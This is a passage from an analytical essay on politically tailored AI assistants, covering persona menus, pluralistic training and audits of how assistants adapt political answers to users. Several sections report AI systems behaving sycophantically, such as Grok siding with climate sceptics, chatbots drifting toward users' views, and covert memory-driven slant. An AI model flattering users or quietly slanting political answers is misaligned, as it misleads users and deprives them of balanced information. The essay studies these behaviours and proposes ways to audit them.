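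A party or church that commissioned an assistant would therefore pass on its blind spots along with its values. Checking the assistant's facts before release would not catch them, because they affect how it responds to news that comes out later.

### What changes when different people rate the answers

Developers can also keep their usual training method and change who rates the answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

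The researchers then trained seven models on each group's ratings separately. Models trained on women's ratings gave less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by about 3.5 percentage points. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring, so the second result is hard to interpret. If its scoring reflects liberals' view of emotional awareness more than conservatives', a model trained on conservatives' ratings would score lower however well it suited conservatives.

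People within each group disagreed a great deal. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, conservatives' toxicity ratings scored 0.33 and liberals' scored 0.39. How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 for training on the majority rating. That 8.4-point difference is more than twice the gap between the women's and men's models. For toxicity at least, a developer may gain more by training one model on every rating, including dissenting ones, than by training a separate model for each group.

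### Hall's menu

An assistant could use any of these methods without telling the user. Hall wants users to choose a viewpoint openly instead. In his example, a user asks whether governments should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors, and then asks what he or she personally should think. An assistant that quietly adapts might notice the user's interest in transgender inclusion from earlier conversations and give the best case against restrictions. The user would never learn that several European countries have tightened their guidelines. An assistant with a menu would offer to analyse the question from, say, an LGBTQ+ rights perspective or a socially conservative one.

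Hall thinks guessing what users want leads assistants to agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. Having users declare their choice also fits the federal purchasing rule, which allows partisan judgements that the user has requested.

Hall built a rough prototype that first gives a neutral answer and then offers a second one from a persona, a set of instructions to argue from a particular outlook. He also sketched three ways to add the idea to an ordinary chatbot:

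| Design | How the user chooses | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation in the conversation | The assistant answers, then offers a partisan analysis | Few people may accept |
| Several viewpoints at once | The assistant shows partisan answers side by side | More to read, and somebody has to decide which viewpoints appear |
| Persona marketplace | The user picks a viewpoint before asking anything political | A nuisance when most conversations aren't political; users may forget their choice or end up in an echo chamber |

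The invitation seems the best default, because everyone gets the neutral answer that both parties' supporters liked most. Only the design that shows several viewpoints gives an opposing argument to people who would not ask for one. The marketplace comes closest to a set of party assistants. It would need a label on every answer, because a choice that someone made months ago and has forgotten is hardly better than a hidden guess.

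A menu would also suit the companies, because they could tell critics that the user had asked for the slant. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes an assistant, and from the investment firm a16z crypto. His argument doesn't depend on their interests, but he hasn't tested it on users. He lists experiments that companies would need to run, including tests of whether people learn more from an assistant that declares its viewpoint or one that quietly adapts to them, and of how much less they would use an assistant that made them choose.

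### Bounds on what users can choose

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) is about how far an assistant should adapt to its user, while Hall is mainly concerned with whether the user knows it is adapting. The paper proposes three tiers of rules. National or international law sets limits that nobody can remove, the company can add its own restrictions or requirements, and users can shape the assistant as they like within both.

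Under this scheme, a user could choose a free-market persona to discuss the minimum wage, and the company could still require it to report employment figures correctly. Such a requirement could rule out many of the views Gab told Arya to hold, but Gab is both the company and the advocate, so the second tier doesn't restrain it. The bounds are therefore firmest when a group's persona runs on a service the group doesn't control. The first tier would vary by country, since denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but protected by the First Amendment in the United States.

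The two proposals work well together. Hall's menu has no obvious rule against a persona that makes false claims, and the second tier could supply one. Kirk and colleagues leave open how an assistant should learn what its user values, and they warn against profiling people without their consent. They cite a system that inferred from the sentence "I miss my mum" that the speaker valued benevolence. With a menu, users choose a viewpoint themselves, so the assistant doesn't need to make guesses like that.

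### The case for tailoring

Tailoring can help most where general assistants serve people badly. Kirk and colleagues mention speakers of dialects and languages that developers neglect. They also describe an early OpenAI system that answered mainly with Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like. A Hindu user planning a wedding would have had to correct it before getting useful help.

Much of this tailoring doesn't involve taking sides. An assistant can write good Welsh, or know the rules of the Ramadan fast, and still give a balanced answer on the minimum wage. Tailoring is harder to separate from taking sides when a faith has its own political teaching, as Catholicism does on fair wages. A Catholic may want to know what the Church teaches without having every answer about economics start from there, which a menu of viewpoints would allow.

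A second argument is about self-determination. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want users and communities to decide which goals an AI system should pursue for them. They distinguish guidance that people have agreed to from goals that technologists impose on them. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the view has some support within the industry. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, argue that training lets a few companies decide what counts as helpful or harmful for everyone, and that consulting the public has changed little. In one exercise, about 1,000 Americans helped to write principles for an Anthropic model. Their principles overlapped little with Anthropic's own, yet the company adopted only one of them in its later models. A community with its own model could choose its principles without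 needing a company's approval. It would also have a place to work out its arguments, which Nancy Fraser thought subordinate groups needed.

Group assistants also give people an alternative to a biased default. Kirk and colleagues found that a few people can have an outsized influence on a general model. In one OpenAI project, five contractors supplied half of the ratings, and in an Anthropic project about 20 workers supplied 80%. If conservatives think the resulting model leans left, as many Democrats also do, they can switch to a rival, which gives the other companies a reason to improve. But the rival can be worse. A conservative who switched from ChatGPT to the version of Arya that Brookings tested would have got a more congenial but much less reliable assistant.

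Trust is a weaker reason for building an assistant for one group. People may well confide in an assistant that shares their outlook, and listen when it corrects them. But Republicans became more interested in using general models after researchers told the models to be neutral, so an assistant doesn't have to be Republican to appeal to them.

### Caricatures, dissenters and leaders

A group assistant can misrepresent its own group. When Zhao and colleagues told a general model which group to answer for, it tended to put too much weight on a single option, even when the group's members were divided. The training text can also be unrepresentative. The right-leaning models in *Modular Pluralism* learned from news outlets and Reddit, but journalists and Reddit posters are not typical conservatives. *Modular Pluralism* warns that a badly chosen set of community models could reinforce stereotypes.

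Members who disagree with their group are even worse off. If a party trains an assistant on its supporters' ratings, the standard method can leave the views of a 40% minority of them almost entirely out of the assistant's answers, as it can in a general model. Separate models protect a minority from the national majority, but they don't protect people who disagree with most of their own group.

Adapting to individuals avoids this. Zhao and colleagues took 100 people from each of 15 surveys and used 12 of each person's answers to predict the other 18. Their method predicted better than giving a model the person's income, religion, age and similar traits. But an assistant that follows each person's opinions no longer represents a community, and it may tell people what they already think. The Center for Information Technology Policy found that ChatGPT's memory did this slightly.

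Hall suggests that companies could work with political groups to write their personas, let anyone publish a persona, or write the personas themselves from the texts and speeches of well-known figures. He used Claude to help write the personas for his prototype, so one company's model helped define every side of the argument. A reader complained that the five personas included a libertarian and a MAGA supporter but no Green, social democrat or old-school Republican.

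Working with the groups would prevent the crudest caricatures, but it would also give their leaders control. Peter and Devlin stress that members constantly argue about what their culture is, and warn that companies can invite participation for show while keeping the real decisions for themselves. Similar disputes arose in Dutch broadcasting, where rival Muslim organisations fought over a single slot. In Britain, a persona written by Reform's leadership would be unlikely to include the views of defectors such as Ben Habib. If the leadership changed its policy on wages, the persona could change overnight, even though many members still held their old views.

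An open marketplace would let Habib's supporters publish their own persona. The company would then have to rank the competing personas, and ranking them by popularity would favour whoever could mobilise the most people, much as the Dutch membership rule did.

Jonathan Stray's test of fairness suggests a better check. A company could show a persona's answers to a random sample of the group's members, ask whether the answers represent them fairly, and publish the results for each faction. If 90% of party officials approved but only 55% of the party's voters did, users would know that the persona represented the officials better than the voters. The persona could also tell users about disagreements within the group, such as that most of the party's supporters want a higher minimum wage but many small-business owners among them do not. Pollsters can easily find a few hundred voters for a large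 party, but they would find it much harder to sample a small faith or the speakers of a minority language, the groups with the best case for an assistant of their own.

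## When an assistant adapts its political answers to the user

Users have no way of knowing why an assistant's answers lean to the right if it personalises them covertly, whereas they would know if they had picked a conservative persona from a menu. When Columbia Journalism Review looked into chatbots' memory, no study had directly tested how that memory affects the news and sources people see.

The Center for Information Technology Policy has since tested its effect on political answers. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine). The participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT a set of questions through their own accounts. The questions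 included how tariffs had affected the country, and whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living mattered most.

ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so a difference between an answer with memory and one without could be due to chance. The extension therefore sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The two answers without memory showed how much ChatGPT varies by chance, and the researchers measured how much variation memory added. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing whether memory had been on.

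Memory increased the average difference in slant by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. On average, answers to Democrats and Republicans moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations.

That is a very small shift. The two figures for the first result imply that one standard deviation is a little over 0.8 points, so answers move about 0.08 points towards the user's side. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average answer would move from the 50th percentile to the 54th. If a Democrat and a Republican asked the same question, their answers would shift in opposite directions, but would end up only about a sixth of a point apart.

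Users would struggle to notice the slant. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources between answers with and without memory, although those with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise, as when an assistant opens with payroll costs for a café owner who asks about the minimum wage. Comparing her answer with a neighbour's might not reveal the slant, because the two would differ somewhat even if ChatGPT had no information about either of them.

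The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers warn that the numbers may change. They have strong evidence that memory adds slant (p < 0.001) but weaker evidence that the slant favours the user's own side (p < 0.05). People who give a research tool access to their ChatGPT account may not be typical users. The comparison could also understate the effect of personalisation, because ChatGPT often still receives some details about the user when memory is off.

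### When users say what they think

Old conversations give an assistant only indirect clues about someone's politics. Many people also state their views in the current conversation, which seems to affect the assistant's answers much more.

For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) held 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In the conversations on abortion, the user makes some small talk, states an opinion in increasingly clear terms and then asks, "So should abortion be legal?" The user presses twice for a direct answer without suggesting which answer they would prefer. The scripts differ only in the opinion, which Timoneda assigned at random from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Some users reveal nothing about themselves. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), or recorded that the system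 had taken no position.

| System | Abortion answers that took no position | Average score of the rest, from the lowest-scoring type of user to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | Moderate for all |
| Gemma 4 (Google's open model) | 100% | No scores |

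The systems answered the same people very differently. GPT almost always took a position, giving liberals firmly liberal answers and strong conservatives a compromise. Gemma never took a position. Grok gave conservatives answers that matched their views but gave liberals answers near the middle.

Timoneda counts an answer as taking no position if it sets out both sides and endorses neither. Anthropic wants Claude to answer this way, so it is not a failure in itself that 92% of answers took no position. Oddly, though, Claude took a position in 48 of 139 answers (35%) to strongly conservative users, but in only about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of the 48 leaned liberal and others conservative, so Claude was not simply agreeing with these users. But it did treat them differently, and they could not have known that other people were getting both sides.

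Average scores don't show whether a system adapts its answers to the user. A system that gives everyone balanced answers averages 5, and so does one that gives liberals answers scoring 8 and conservatives answers scoring 2. If refusals count as 5, a system that never answers also averages 5. Tests of a model's default answers can't distinguish these systems because they never vary the user.

Averages can also hide a change from one version to the next. Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026. When that version took a position, it agreed with users on both sides, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 had stopped agreeing with liberals but still agreed with conservatives. With refusals scored as 5, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72. Timoneda cannot tell whether xAI intended the change.

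On questions with a settled answer, most of the systems kept to it whatever the user believed. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics almost the same answer as people who fully accepted the science. Grok's answers scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.78 when the user was a strong sceptic. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, Grok took their side outright and called the warming mostly natural, which is clear sycophancy. Gemma stayed accurate but took no position in almost half of its answers to sceptics, so it was least likely to give a plain answer to the users who could learn most from one.

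Timoneda included a question with nothing at stake, about pineapple on pizza, and every system agreed with users on it. The systems that did not do the same on abortion were therefore capable of adapting, but something in their training or instructions prevented it.

*AI Pandering* (2026) found much more adaptation than Timoneda did. AI-simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, revealing their politics without stating an ideology. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. Timoneda also tested vaccine safety, but found that answers on it mostly changed little, as with climate change. The results may differ because the simulated users in *AI Pandering* could argue back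 freely while Timoneda's followed a script, or because the studies tested different versions of the models.

These effects are far larger than the one from ChatGPT's memory. GPT's average answer on abortion varied by as much as 3.6 points out of 10, depending on who was asking. The studies used different questions and scales, so the exact ratio between their effects isn't reliable. But it makes sense that a few plain statements of opinion would influence a model more than months of recipes and work emails. Timoneda reached GPT, Claude and Grok through developer interfaces, so the consumer apps could adapt either more or less than this.

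### Whose arguments a model accepts

Some users can also persuade a model more easily than others can. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested four open models from the Qwen and Llama families with arguments from 5,376 debates on Debate.org. By the fifth exchange, the models were accepting 39% of arguments from left-wing users, 15.5% from right-wing users and 3.3% from users on the radical right.

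Those figures exaggerate the difference because left-wing users were often defending positions the models already held. Also, only 362 of the conversations lasted five rounds. After the researchers adjusted for the model's starting position and other differences, the gap between left and right was 7.6 percentage points.

They then used AI-generated debaters to separate the position from the politics of the debater defending it. A left-wing debater might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing one because it gives the state too much power. With the position held constant, the models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing debater's argument. Even when the position was conservative, the models accepted arguments from left-wing debaters 37% of the time and from radical right-wing debaters 10.8% of the time.

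The left-wing arguments may have been better. Human reviewers checked that the arguments were of similar quality, but people's judgements of quality can also depend on their politics.

The researchers could change the pattern by changing a model's training data. They trained copies of one small Qwen model on matching sets of articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. The Wikipedia copy favoured left-wing debaters by 13.1 points, while the Grokipedia copy favoured right-wing ones by 1.2 points, which is close to no preference. The result may therefore not apply to commercial assistants, whose training differs. In Timoneda's audit, most systems agreed more readily with liberals than with conservatives, but Claude and Grok did not.

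Unequal treatment of this kind would matter most where people use an AI to settle arguments, as users of the social network X regularly do in public with Grok. When Elbouanani and colleagues put both sides of each Debate.org debate into one conversation, the models favored the left-wing participant in 61% of cases and the right-wing participant in 33%. Human voters split much more evenly on the same debates.

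### Hints and open arguments

Even a strongly adapted answer will have little effect on politics if it doesn't change people's opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot started arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. It did this only when it could raise the subject naturally, and at most once per conversation. Other users kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end, a random group of these users had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

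Eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open argument moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts correspond to gains in support of about 1 percentage point and 21 percentage points.

The hints had so little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the targeted users had seen any mention of basic income. Adding economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page raised this to 60%. If the hints had no effect on the 40% who never saw them, the effect on those who did was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open argument, so a passing remark must also be less persuasive than a sustained argument.

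This is reassuring about assistants that bring up politics uninvited, but less so about people who ask political questions themselves. Earlier in the study, the researchers had paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media favourably to some users and gave others a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A voter who asks ChatGPT about a Senate race is in much the same position as those users.

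Both tests used a chatbot with a fixed aim, whereas ChatGPT's memory moved answers towards what users already believed. Agreeing with users won't change their minds, but it could make them more certain or leave them unaware of the other side's case.

### Like-minded and opposing chatbots

In early experiments on this danger, published in 2024, Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao found that people who looked into a public issue with a chatbot asked more one-sided questions than people who used an ordinary search engine. A chatbot that shared the user's opinion made the problem worse. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, but an audit of their answers would still miss this effect, because the users narrowed their own questions.

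Like-minded chatbots may be less of a problem on questions of fact. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots. One relied on left-leaning outlets such as the *Guardian* and the other on right-leaning ones such as Fox News, and each conveyed its side's principles. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in news headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about them and rated them again.

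In the first experiment, trust in a headline rose by 0.93 points when a chatbot correctly called it true, and fell by 0.78 when a chatbot correctly called it false. It made little difference whether the chatbot shared the user's politics. The main exception was true headlines that favoured the party the user opposed. For these, a chatbot that sided with that party increased trust somewhat less than one that seemed moderate.

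People believed the chatbots' mistakes too. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. In the second experiment, people could choose a chatbot, and 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The left-leaning chatbot recognised true headlines 88% to 91% of the time, and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%. If each party's supporters had their own fact-checker, the people with the less accurate one would probably trust it just as much. The gap in accuracy could easily be wider in practice, because He and colleagues told both chatbots to consult independent fact-checkers whenever possible, and a party might not give its chatbot that instruction.

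Warning people that an assistant is politically biased can make them more sceptical of what it says. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans who each held a common economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, discussed it with ChatGPT. The model's task was to persuade them of the view most economists hold while remaining truthful. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less (margin of error 16% to 40%). The share who gave up the misconception completely was 22% with the warning, compared with 34% without it.

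People who saw the strongest warning about bias wrote more and argued back more. ChatGPT was correcting an error, so they were resisting accurate information, though the same response to a slanted assistant would be healthy. Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned towards Republicans, and Republicans read that it leaned towards Democrats. The warning made it less persuasive to both groups, regardless of its actual leaning. Politicians who want their supporters to ignore an inconvenient fact could therefore partly succeed by calling the assistant biased, although most of the persuasive effect remained even with the strongest warning.

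Feelings about the other party may change for different reasons than beliefs do. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The baseline was a chatbot that posed as a supporter of the participant's own party and agreed with them, which makes the study a fair test of something like a party assistant.

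Before the conversations, people felt 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. Compared with the baseline, a chatbot from the other party that agreed with the user narrowed this gap by 5.3 points, of which 4.3 came from warmer feelings towards the other party. A chatbot from the user's own party that disagreed narrowed it by 3.1 points, mainly by making people cooler towards their own party. Neither had a clear effect on people's views on the issue.

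Nearly all of these benefits had disappeared in a follow-up at least four weeks later. People also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, which gives a company little reason to offer them. Because everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, we can't tell whether the agreeable fellow-partisan chatbot widened the gap or just failed to narrow it.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared three types of chatbot as preparation for a discussion with another person. People who had talked to a chatbot that opposed their views changed their opinions more than the other participants did. The study suggests that people find it easier to explore an opposing view with a chatbot because they don't fear embarrassment. If so, helping people explore opposing views is one of the better uses of chatbots, and an assistant that quietly takes the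 user's side doesn't offer it.

### Do assistants pull people towards the centre?

In a more hopeful Financial Times analysis from March 2026, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch argued that chatbots draw people away from extreme positions and towards the views of experts. The article's opening, quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), compares chatbots to radio and television, where high costs limited broadcasting to elites. That description fits the early television networks but hardly fits American talk radio after 1987.

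According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, Burn-Murdoch had chatbots discuss 61 topics from a large American election survey with simulated users. Half of the users came with no background information. Grok moved conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left. On average, all of the chatbots moved hardliners on both sides towards the centre, even when the chatbots knew the user's politics. They almost never endorsed conspiracy theories, such as a link between vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

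No real person changed their mind in this study. In UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch explains that Burn-Murdoch calculated each change of opinion with a formula:

new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer.

Suppose −10 is the far left, +10 is the far right, and users move 20% of the way towards the answer they get. A hardliner at 9 who gets an answer at 2 moves to 7.6. If the chatbot flatters this user with an answer at 8, the user still moves to 8.8. In this model, hardliners move towards the centre whenever an answer is less extreme than they are, however much the chatbot has adapted to them. The 20% weight affects only how far they move.

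Rosen-Birch objects that the research Burn-Murdoch cited does not support the weight, because the models it tested were trying to persuade people. The results from Velez and colleagues strengthen this objection. An open attempt at persuasion moved people about ten times as far as hints in everyday use, so a weight based on open persuasion would greatly overstate the effect of those hints.

Rosen-Birch's complaint that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy is weaker, since the article says that the results hold after allowing for it. But that reply depends on whether simulated users bring out sycophancy as well as real ones do. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, criticizes the article for giving no evidence that social media is populist, but the article's claim about chatbots doesn't depend on its claim about social media.

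Burn-Murdoch's finding is compatible with much of the evidence that assistants adapt. In Timoneda's audit, GPT's answers on abortion averaged 4.8 for strong conservatives and as much as 8.4 for liberals. People at either extreme who moved towards the answer they received would move towards the centre, as Burn-Murdoch says. But they would also have read quite different answers to the same question, which makes it harder to argue from a common starting point. Some answers also don't pull users towards the centre. When DeepSeek took a position with strong conservatives, its answers averaged 0.1, about as extreme as the scale allows.

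LSE, one of the institutions behind a study of AI persuasion, reports that special training made models up to 51% more persuasive and certain prompts made them 27% more persuasive. Giving a model personal information about each user helped much less. A company that wanted to abuse its assistant to change public opinion would therefore gain more by instructing it to argue for a position than by having it study each user, but outsiders could also more easily detect a campaign aimed at everyone.

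### Checking answers that only one person sees

Anyone who doubted the counts of guests on GB News could check them by watching the same programmes, but an assistant's answers are private, so there is no shared record to check. A user who gets an answer presenting both sides can't know that another user got a firm opinion, so few people would have reason to complain.

Detecting a small slant also takes a lot of answers. Suppose a regulator collects unrelated answers from Democrats and Republicans and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about

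2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² ≈ 1,570

answers from each group. Fifty complaints would tell it nothing. Comparing answers from the same account, with memory on and off, requires fewer because it removes many of the other differences between users. That is why the Princeton researchers could learn something from 160 people.

Researchers can collect answers in several ways, each with a weakness. Scripted users, like Timoneda's, differ only in their politics, so the cause of any difference in answers is clear, but they lack the months of history that real accounts contain. Volunteers have that history, but there are few of them and they choose to take part. An intermediate approach is to give test accounts a history. CyberScoop reports that States United, an American non-profit, tested Google's AI answers about elections in private browsing mode and with accounts that had visited election-sceptical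 websites. AI companies hold the fullest records of real conversations, but outsiders would have to trust them to select and analyse those records honestly.

Whichever method they use, researchers or regulators would need to record:

- the whole conversation leading up to the question, since the user may have revealed a political view several messages earlier
- whatever else the assistant received about the user, such as memories, custom instructions, name and location
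- the date, the version of the model and any hidden instructions
- the full answer and its sources, including answers that refuse or take no position
- several answers to the same question, with personalisation on and off
- the user's politics, as reported by the user and not as guessed by the assistant

Timoneda wants developers to publish some of the results in model cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. For each topic, a developer would report how many users get an answer, whether users' politics affect their chance of getting one, whether their politics affect what it says, and what a refusal conveys. The developer would repeat the test for every release. The timing matters because a model can become unavailable. Nobody can query Grok 3 any more, so Timoneda could compare the two versions of Grok only by having saved the earlier conversations.

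Chara Podimata of MIT, who worked on an earlier study of what models say about elections, told Fortune (2025) that such research should accompany every American election. MIT researchers have since started a project to document what the main AI systems say about elections, according to the MIT News article *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

Privacy is the hardest part. An answer that draws on memory may mention an illness or an employer, and a record of someone's political questions reveals a good deal about how they are likely to vote. The Princeton researchers let participants read every answer and hide any part of it, then used software to remove sensitive details. That works for volunteers, but a government agency that collected such conversations from the general public would be a greater danger than a shift of 0.10 standard deviations, especially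 if the governing party appointed its head. It would be safer for independent researchers to work with volunteers and for regulators to see only the totals.

Companies could also make auditing easier by adapting their assistants' answers less. Sarah Cen, who worked on the earlier MIT study with Podimata, told Fortune it could be better to start with a fairly generic answer and let the user shape the conversation from there. Everyone who asked about the minimum wage would then get roughly the same first answer, and an auditor could check it without seeing anybody's account.
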